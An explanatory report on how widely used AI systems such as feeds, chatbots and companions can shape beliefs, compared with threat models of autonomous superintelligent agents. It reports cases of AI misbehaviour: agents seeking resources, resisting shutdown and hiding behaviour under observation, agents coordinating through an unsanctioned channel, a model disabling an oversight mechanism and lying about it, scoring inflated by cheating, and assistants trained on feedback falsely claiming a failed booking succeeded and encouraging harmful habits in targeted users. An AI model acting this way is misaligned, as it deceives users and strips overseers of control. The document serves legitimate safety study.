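# Threat models for widely used AI systems that shape beliefs and choices without full autonomy

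## What are these AI systems, and what is a threat model?

A mediating system is an AI system through which people get information or make decisions, while still acting for themselves. Examples include a social media feed and a chatbot that answers a question about a rash. The system determines what appears on the screen, in what order and often in what words, and the person then votes, buys, prescribes, posts or does nothing. Several of these systems now reach more than a billion people each, so a slant too small to notice in one conversation can recur in an enormous number of them. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe is instead about autonomous agents, which take actions themselves to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction.

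### Six kinds of mediating system

A ranked feed is the stream of posts or videos in an app such as Instagram, which software orders separately for each user. Someone who opens the app on a bus sees a few dozen of the thousands of posts available. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That count covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, but people use the last two mainly for private messages, so the audience for the feeds is smaller.

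Search engines also rank content, but many now generate written answers as well. A parent who asks Google about a child's fever may see an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. Google said in June 2026 that these summaries reached more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Mode, a more conversational version of the search page, reached over 1 billion, and Google did not disclose how far the two audiences overlap. The Pew Research Center examined 68,879 Google searches from March 2025 and found that users clicked ordinary results in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. EconoTimes noted that this comparison does not establish that the summaries caused the difference.

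General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language on subjects as varied as tenancy deposits, recipes and divorce. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026) and 1.2 billion weekly users by September. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). In the European Union, ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users, enough for regulators to designate it a very large search engine (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

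ChatGPT's uses overlap with those of search engines. OpenAI says that ChatGPT receives about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* adds that the company has not explained how it compared the two.

Companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots with a lasting personality that people use for friendship, romance or comfort. A typical user might be a teenager who tells the same invented character about school every night. In a spring 2025 survey of US teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, published as *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Companion users are hard to count accurately because some people use a general assistant in the same way.

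A writing aid suggests or rewrites text that the user will send under their own name, such as a complete reply to a colleague's email or a politer version of a complaint. It also reaches everyone who reads that text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) used shifts in word frequencies to estimate how much published text had machine help. By late 2024, the estimate was roughly 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial firms and up to 24% in corporate press releases.

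Decision aids give a professional a score, a flag or a recommendation, and the professional decides. A radiologist, for instance, may see a box drawn around a suspicious shadow on a mammogram. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of US physicians reported using AI in their practice in 2024, up from 38% the year before. Many of them meant help with notes and paperwork, so the share who take clinical advice from AI is lower.

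These figures can't be added together, because Meta counts daily users, OpenAI weekly users and Google monthly users, and one person can easily appear in four of the totals. The figures also come from the companies themselves. Independent surveys suggest less regular use than the company totals do. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% had ever used an AI chatbot and 24% used one daily, EconoTimes reported. For feeds and search summaries, a large audience is also weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because many people who see a summary came only to search the web.

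A single app can both mediate and act as an autonomous agent, so the useful distinction is between ways of using a system. An assistant that explains the difference between two flights is mediating, but it begins to act when it chooses one and buys the ticket. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that people already use the Gemini app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", and Google plans to bring similar features to Search, according to Rijo. Meta launched a personal agent named Muse in August 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by October, Veiga reported.

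### How developers train them

A feed uses a prediction model. Each time the app shows a post, it records facts about the post and the user (topic, author, length, what the user watched yesterday) and what the user did next. Engineers fit the model to millions of these records, adjusting its internal numbers until its predicted probabilities of a click, a share or a long view come close to what people did.

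When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few hundred or a few thousand candidate posts and predicts each reaction to each post. It combines the predictions into a score and sorts by score. A simple version of the score is

score = (w₁ × probability of a click) + (w₂ × probability of a share)

where the company picks the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose a click counts 1 and a share counts 10. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.2. A post with a 6% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.46 and goes higher up, although fewer people will click on it. The user's reactions become new records, and the engineers retrain the model on them. Over time, then, the model learns from behaviour that its own earlier rankings helped to produce.

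The first stage of building an AI assistant is pre-training, in which a developer trains a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of writing. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the network to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting language model can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

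The developer next trains the model on written examples of good replies and then turns to human feedback. People see two replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Collecting such a judgement for every reply the model will ever write is impossible, so the developer trains a second network, the preference model (also known as a reward model), to predict the judgements. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

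probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The developer then has the assistant write many replies, scores them with the preference model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from changing too much from its original version, because training on the score alone tends to produce odd, badly written replies that still score well.

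Developers have since changed this basic recipe, and their methods vary. They now use AI models for some of the comparisons, guided by written principles, and train on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Answer engines add a retrieval step, in which software fetches web pages for the language model to use in its reply. Companions and writing aids mostly run on the same kind of language model with different instructions. Many decision aids are simpler systems trained on past cases with known outcomes, such as scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed.

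Developers use clicks and preference ratings as proxies for whether a post or reply served the person well. Because these proxies are imperfect, the systems can influence people in ways nobody intended.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines several terms that people use loosely in everyday speech. Persuasion is the broadest and covers any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, with its aim in the open, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation changes a decision by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.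 Nudging changes the setting in which a person chooses. Coercion forcibly removes options and is not a form of manipulation.

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to move customers into a new savings account. If the chatbot explains the interest rates and withdrawal limits and openly recommends the new account, it is using rational persuasion. If it says that parents who care about their children's future switched weeks ago, it is manipulating the customer, even if those parents did switch. If it falsely tells the customer that the old account will close on Friday, it is deceiving them. A form with the new account already ticked is a nudge, since the customer can untick the box. Freezing the old account until the customer agrees would be coercion. Philosophers dispute the border between nudging and manipulation, because a default works partly through people's failure to think about it. Ranked feeds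 are always near that border because any order makes some posts easier to reach than others, so no order is neutral.

The word "deliberately" is harder to apply. Akbulut and colleagues include it in their definitions of both manipulation and deception, and it fits a chatbot whose operator has instructed it to pursue a hidden aim. A ranking model has no intentions in any ordinary sense, yet it can learn to rank posts that provoke anger higher because they hold attention. For such systems, it makes more sense to count influence as manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, whether or not anyone intended it. This broader definition includes some clumsy design as well as the sinister cases. Deception is harder to separate from intent. An assistant that misstates a drug dose because it learned a wrong figure in training has made an error rather than deceived the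 patient, though the patient may suffer just as much.

Manipulation can also fail, so Akbulut and colleagues separate two harms. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which disrespects the person's ability to deliberate whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes a belief or an action to the person's detriment. The measure for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues in its messages. The measure for outcome harm is efficacy, which is how far people change afterwards. In these experiments, participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then made a choice about committing real money. The researchers compared them with people who had only read information cards. Efficacy measured this way includes any change caused by good arguments, so a high figure is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

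### The parts of a threat model

Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that low-level harm to individuals amounts to large-scale harm to a society. Settling whether it does requires an account of how the system could cause the harm, as well as definitions. Safety researchers call such an account a threat model. The term comes from computer security, where engineers list what they want to protect, who might attack it and how. This report uses it more broadly, to include harm without an attacker.

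A threat model in this sense has seven parts, which the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, can illustrate. A public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor reconstructed the outbreak of May 2000 almost day by day.

| Part | What it covers | Walkerton, May 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The people or things that could suffer harm | The health of about 5,000 residents |
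| Source | Where the harm begins | Dangerous bacteria, chiefly a strain of *E. coli*, in cattle manure on a farm near a shallow well |
| Pathway | The steps from source to victim | Heavy rain washed the bacteria into the well, and the pumps carried them to household taps |
| Conditions | What must also be true for the harm to occur | Too little chlorine in the water, no continuous monitor on the well, and operators who had falsified their records for years |
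| Severity | How bad the harm is and how many it reaches | Seven deaths and more than 2,300 people ill |
| Warning signs | What an observer could notice in time | A laboratory report of contamination, then children with bloody diarrhoea |
| Safeguards | What would prevent or limit the harm | Automatic chlorine monitors, a duty on laboratories to alert health officials, and a prompt notice to boil water |

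Nobody in Walkerton set out to poison anyone. The inquiry did not fault the farmer, who had followed accepted practice in spreading the manure, and the operators drank the water themselves. Everyone relied on the water system and normally benefited from it, but it carried the contamination to the whole town within days. While people fell ill, the utility's manager withheld the bad laboratory result from the health authorities.

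This table is easy to fill in with hindsight, but for a harm that has not yet happened, several cells hold estimates or guesses, and severity is often the least certain. The format still helps because it shows where two people disagree, even if they haven't settled how probable the harm is. One critic may accept the source but deny that any pathway leads from it to serious damage, while another may accept the whole pathway but argue that existing safeguards already block it.

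### The contrasting case

In the best-known threat model for advanced AI, the AI systems themselves take the harmful actions. Developers build agents that are better than people at planning, programming and research, but training leaves those agents with goals the developers didn't intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and without the risk of being switched off. A capable agent therefore has reason to acquire these resources, avoid being switched off, and behave well under observation until it no longer needs to. Many such agents, perhaps copies of one model, could coordinate to cover for one another, copy themselves to computers outside their developers' reach, break into other systems and disable whatever would let people stop them. Humanity could lose control over its own future and, in the worst versions, might not survive. Researchers disagree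 sharply about how likely any of this is. A mediating system can do damage only by influencing what people believe and choose, but it can do so without having a goal of its own or trying to escape human control.

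## How does the danger differ from that of an autonomous superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. No developer has announced one, so the table below compares a forecast with products that people already use. The entries describe the typical case of each danger, and several have exceptions.

| | Mediating systems | Autonomous superintelligent agents |
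|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | A company's choice of training target, or the aims of whoever uses the system | A goal the agent acquired in training, against its developers' intentions |
| Coordination | None needed, since people who use the same model get the same slant | Agents communicate and divide up the work |
| Role of human action | People carry out the harmful steps | Agents act directly, and people fail to stop them |
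| Capability needed | Low: a model that predicts clicks can be enough | Very high, including long-range planning and evading oversight |
| Speed | Usually months or years | Possibly days, after a longer hidden preparation |
| What detection requires | Statistics over many outputs that look harmless one at a time | Catching one clearly bad act, such as switching off a monitor |
| Reversibility | Good at first, worse as people lose skills or alternatives | Poor or none |
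| Where the defence sits | Product design, outside audits, rival sources of information, users' own judgement | Training, monitoring, and limits on what an agent can reach |

### Goals, coordination and capability

Both dangers can begin with training on an imperfect target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. A developer may reward a poor proxy for what they want, as a company does when it trains a feed on clicks. Or the model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

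Both kinds of system can have a bad target, but a capable agent might act to prevent engineers from correcting it. A ranking model keeps sorting posts badly until an engineer changes the target, and nothing in the model resists the change.

Agents that work together usually have to exchange messages, which an investigator can look for, whereas millions of conversations with one assistant can share a bias without any communication between them. Planned coordination between agents has already occurred. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments had communicated through an unsanctioned channel and coordinated their work over several days.

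A mediating system does harm through people, who may also be able to prevent it. A nurse who reads a wrong dose on the screen can doubt it or ask someone else. This safeguard weakens when the second opinion comes from the same model, or when checking takes longer than the task itself.

With autonomous agents, human decisions matter earlier. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to a power grid or a cloud computing account.

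The threat from an autonomous superintelligence depends on demanding capabilities, because an agent would have to combine long-range planning, concealment and resistance to shutdown in the real world over a long period. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems fell well short, partly because agents lost track of longer tasks. That reason is already dated. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

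Influencing people takes much less capability than autonomous superintelligence would, and mediating systems such as feeds and chatbots have been able to do it for some time. Researchers have observed parts of the pathway from these systems to harm, but they don't know how severe the harm to a whole society could become. The dispute over autonomous agents is mostly about the pathway itself. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

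### Speed, detection and repair

The table's entries on speed are the least dependable. A developer can give hundreds of millions of people a new version of an assistant within days, so a slant can begin suddenly even if its effects on beliefs and skills build up slowly. Loss-of-control scenarios also vary in pace. Catastrophe researchers distinguish decisive risk, which comes from one abrupt event, from accumulative risk, which comes from many smaller harms. Neither widely used assistants nor an autonomous superintelligence poses a danger that fits wholly into one type.

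A company can usually reverse a bad ranking rule quickly, and users can delete the app. But some consequences remain, such as an election result, a death, or a skill that a generation of trainees never learned. Repair is also harder when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because the developer can't recall the copies.

The two dangers differ more clearly in how they can be detected. Suppose two insurers offer identical policies, and an assistant that should recommend each half the time recommends one of them 52% of the time. No single answer looks wrong. In 100 answers, an auditor would expect 50 recommendations for that insurer and find about 52. Chance typically shifts such a count by half the square root of the number of answers, which here is 5, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant favors that insurer. In 10,000 answers, the auditor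 would find about 5,200 recommendations instead of 5,000. Chance typically shifts that count by only 50, so the auditor could detect the bias.

The auditor also has to know that half is the correct share. That is clear when two insurance policies are identical, but people who disagree about immigration will often disagree about what a neutral answer on it looks like, so even a precise measurement of an assistant's slant would do little to resolve whether it is biased.

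A single transcript can be enough to show that an agent is dangerous. In a laboratory test that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about its actions when confronted. Such transcripts are hard to get because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently outside tests. When many agents work together, even a complete set of transcripts may not be enough. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* worried that harmful coordination won't be obvious from any individual transcript. People who oversee large groups of agents may therefore need statistical methods too.

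Defences against manipulation are more likely to restrict useful features than defences against an autonomous superintelligence. Few customers want an agent to switch off its monitor, so a developer who prevents this loses little. But influence is part of what people want from a tutor or a doctor, and Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of 40 scientists argues that governments should focus on product design, shifting their attention from individual pieces of content to the systems that target and amplify them.

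### Accident, misuse and structural risk

An older division sorts AI risks by cause, regardless of the type of system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most analysts used two categories, misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to the person or machine that seems to be at fault.

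Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. Historians still debate this, but if the interpretation is right, the railways did great damage while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

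Incentives also affect the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision software. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. The company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit at the time. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

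The practical test is whether the risk would fall much if one person or company behaved differently. If it wouldn't, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest treating the problem like an avalanche and asking why the slope became so steep, rather than what set it off. For example, a company whose feed favours angry posts might tone them down. If its users then move to a rival that still favours angry posts, people see about as much anger as before, and the problem is largely structural. If the users stay, the company can fix the problem alone.

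Mediating systems and autonomous agents can each pose a danger through accidents, misuse or structural risk, so classifying the first as structural and the second as accidental would be too simple. A developer may accidentally train an assistant to flatter people, or a government may misuse one for propaganda. An agent with an unintended goal is an accident, an agent that carries out a criminal's instructions is misuse, and a race that pushes companies to deploy agents before testing them properly is structural.

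The categories also overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up to the 2019 article, acknowledges that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Negligence is also hard to classify, because nobody intends the harm but somebody should have prevented it. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed it between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that calling a product failure an accident still invites people to blame the maker, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. This is a drawback of applying the term to feeds and companions, because a company that knows its product harms some users, and could change it at modest cost, shouldn't be able to use the word to avoid blame.

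### Where two international reports put influence on people

Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which they define as risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI. Influence on people appears in all three groups. Manipulation falls under malicious use, although that section also covers unintended harm, such as psychological dependence on a chatbot. Under malfunctions, persuasion is one of the capabilities that could help an AI system escape control. Systemic risks include risks to human autonomy, such as weakened critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on companions.

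In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people's control weakens because they adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily for decisions. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form and cover scenarios similar to the passive form only partly, under human autonomy. The passive form better describes the danger from mediating systems, and it resembles what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

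Their scope also leaves out ordinary feed-ranking models. They cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, and concentrate on risks at the frontier of its capabilities. A feed-ranking model does one job and isn't at that frontier. Social media platforms therefore come up mainly as places where AI-generated content spreads, and Bengio and colleagues say the platforms' role in distributing it needs more research.

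The United Nations panel, which published its findings in July 2026, also concentrates on general-purpose AI but says more about feeds. It organises its findings by area of life, covering persuasion and engagement-driven algorithms under human rights, information and democracy, and companions under individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. Its security section lists sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user), deception and loss of control as prominent alignment risks, meaning ways AI behaviour diverges from human goals.

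The panel places the same behaviour in two categories, and the choice of category can affect who is expected to deal with it. Flattery classed as an alignment failure is a problem for a developer's safety researchers. If it is classed as a threat to public information or to children, media regulators and child protection agencies also have grounds to act.

The panel distinguishes agents sharply from other AI systems. It calls them a "governance step change" because existing institutions oversee software that has a person in the loop, and agents can cause harm without an identifiable person in that role. But the changes it lists include continuous, automated influence operations, in which agents act by persuading people.

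The two reports aren't fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs one and co-chairs the other. Both identify the same weakness in the evidence. The United Nations panel says that the pathway from individual conversations to effects on a whole society "remains poorly understood", since most studies capture a moment rather than a cumulative trend. Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to broader social harm as highly speculative.

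### Why the line is blurred

Autonomy comes in degrees. An assistant that helps someone choose an electricity supplier might explain the tariffs, or fill in the application for the customer to check. With more permission, it could submit the form after one click of approval, or switch suppliers every year without asking. The customer does less at each step, and by the time they approve a form they haven't read, it is hard to say who made the decision. Human approval is therefore a weak way to distinguish autonomous systems from others. The United Nations panel notes that putting a human reviewer at every step doesn't automatically improve the outcome.

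Researchers have tried to measure how much an agent can do alone. METR estimates a model's task horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The estimate can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score...* (2026) reports that METR put the horizon of one OpenAI model at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which it considers the test reliable. A task horizon also measures only a model's ability, not how much its operator allows it to do.

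When a developer uses one model as both adviser and agent, any slant from training is likely to appear in both roles. An assistant that favours one insurer when giving advice could also favour it when buying the policy itself, and the customer would lose the chance to notice before paying.

An autonomous agent could also use persuasion. It might convince an employee to give it access to a computer it can't break into, or talk its overseers out of shutting it down. Bengio and colleagues expect that agents may pose greater manipulation risks than chatbots because they can do more than talk. An agent could research people, order them presents or blackmail them. A developer who tests only whether an agent can defeat technical safeguards would not learn whether it can manipulate people.

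Ordinary mediating systems could make that route easier. Bengio and colleagues suggest that some people who form strong emotional attachments to AI systems may seek to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons. They also report an argument that heavy reliance on AI could erode the decision-making skills people need to oversee it in critical sectors. There is little evidence for either effect so far, but either would weaken the defences against an autonomous agent without anyone having planned it.

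## How can a system learn to influence people when nobody intends it?

A feed that developers train on clicks scores well when it shows people what they already like, but also when people come to like what it shows. Similarly, a user may give an assistant a thumbs-up because its answer was right or because it was flattering. The training software records the click or thumbs-up but not the reason for it, and makes whatever preceded it more likely. Influence can therefore grow without anyone intending it. Researchers call a change that a system causes in what its users want a preference shift.

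### A two-step example

Suppose an app shows a user one news item in the morning and one in the evening, and its score is the expected number of clicks. The user has a 0.5 probability of clicking on varied news each time. They have a 0.4 probability of clicking on a first outrage story, but seeing it shifts their taste and raises the probability to 0.8 for the next one.

A system that maximises only the next click shows varied news in the morning, because varied news earns 0.5 clicks and outrage earns 0.4. A system that maximises the day's clicks compares plans for the whole day. Varied news twice earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 clicks, and outrage twice earns 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the system shows outrage. It loses 0.1 clicks in the morning and gains 0.3 in the evening, entirely because the morning's outrage changed the user.

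Engineers could subtract a penalty from the score when the user's taste shifts. Outrage leads by 0.2, so any penalty above 0.2 makes varied news the better plan. But the lead grows with the number of items. Over ten items, outrage scores 0.4 + (9 × 0.8) = 7.6 and varied news scores 5.0, so a one-off penalty would have to exceed 2.6. The company would also have to detect the shift from clicks alone. If someone clicks on more angry stories one week, their taste may have changed, or that week's news may have been infuriating.

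### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked on both problems with simulated users. They trained a model on records of what the users had seen and chosen, to predict how an undeployed recommender would change their tastes. They used two standards for acceptable change, the user's original tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender.

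In the simulation, some tastes made users more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The table shows the value of the items users chose, judged by their tastes at the time (engagement) and by each of the two standards.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Next-step recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
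| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it changed users' tastes so much that its choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. The gains in the lower two rows are less impressive than they look, because the penalty directly rewarded the system for those scores.

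A company could start on this with the records it already has. When the researchers trained the recommenders on a user model learned from recorded choices, the three scores still added up to 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. But they had designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and they acknowledged that real preferences are more complicated. A random feed also poorly represents life without an algorithm, and a penalty for departing from it would penalize a feed for introducing someone to jazz.

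### If the system optimises only the next step

Many feeds predict only how a user will react to the next post. In the two-step example, such a system would show varied news, because a system can't learn a plan whose benefit falls outside the period its score covers. This is a fair objection to the idea that every feed learns to reshape its users.

Some influence, however, is rewarded immediately. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next step doesn't account for that loss. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some kinds of influence and encourages others. With an assistant, the influence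 and the reward often occur in a single exchange, because the user reads a flattering reply and then rates it.

A next-step system can also shift tastes by accident. If the user in the example had started with a 0.51 probability of clicking on outrage, the system would have shown it, and their taste would still have changed. In the 2022 simulation, the next-step recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-term one, but not as far.

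Selecting between versions of a system can reintroduce the longer time horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems whose output changes the data they later receive. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would raise the score but the training method doesn't lead the system to learn it.

To test this, the researchers had a simple program choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should defect every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, although each program still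 learned only from its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate received points from their earlier cooperation, so they survived the selection. Cooperation here stands for giving up some reward now to change future conditions, as the outrage plan does.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender, where selection made users' interests change faster and further. They had built the tendency to change into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that selection can strengthen it. They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

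A company does something similar if it trains several feeds to predict the next click and keeps the one whose users return most often over the following month. The feed is then effectively optimized over a month, even though it was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested automated selection rather than a company's choice between feeds, so their results don't show how large the effect would be in a real feed.

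### Whose preferences should count

A penalty discourages every shift, but people go to teachers and therapists partly to be changed. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses one fixed function to assign a value to each action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let that function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. They call this an influenceable reward function.

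In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob doesn't want them, so the first costs 100 points. It also converts him, and each later one is worth 100 points to the new Bob. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it is optimising over three steps or more. The later Bob is content with this, while the earlier Bob would have refused. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement the system should maximise, including these five:

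| Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every objection the person had along the way |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| Every possible version of the person, none of whom may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

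All eight either permitted influence that people might not want or were too cautious to be useful. Even a system that serves a person's original preferences can influence them. Derek, for example, wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves this original ambition would urge him into poetry, which would make him want to stop.

The right rule can't be found by mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe a good change. Many people would approve if the system encouraged a reluctant beginner to practise the piano and the beginner came to love it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But a company has to use some rule, even if nobody there has considered the alternatives. A feed that maximises total clicks, for example, already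 uses the first rule in the table.

### How approval produces flattery

For assistants, the best-studied unintended influence is sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on human preferences can increase it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an assistant against a preference model. In an idealised version, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

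original probability × e^(β × r)

where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds, the untrained model agrees in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections, so raters prefer them about 73% of the time. With β at 1, training raises the share of agreeing replies to about 40%, and with β at 2, to about 65%. If corrections scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to about 8% with β at 1. Training makes whichever kind of reply scores higher more common, but it has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with the mistake to begin with.

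Shapira and colleagues tested whether preference models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger set made the assistant more sycophantic. On the rest, where the corrections scored higher, it made the assistant less sycophantic.

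Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since someone with a misconception will tend to reward a reply that repeats it. They haven't tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the same person who asked the question.

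To remedy this, they propose subtracting points from replies that agree with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, subtracting one point brings agreement back to 20%. The method needs software that reliably recognises agreement, including agreement an assistant conveys through tone or omission. If that software makes systematic errors, training may teach the assistant to exploit them.

### Targeting the users who reward it

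Sycophancy of this kind comes from learning what raters like on average. An assistant trained on its own users' feedback can also learn which of them to treat differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

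In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise those users from background information about them. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such an obvious cue.

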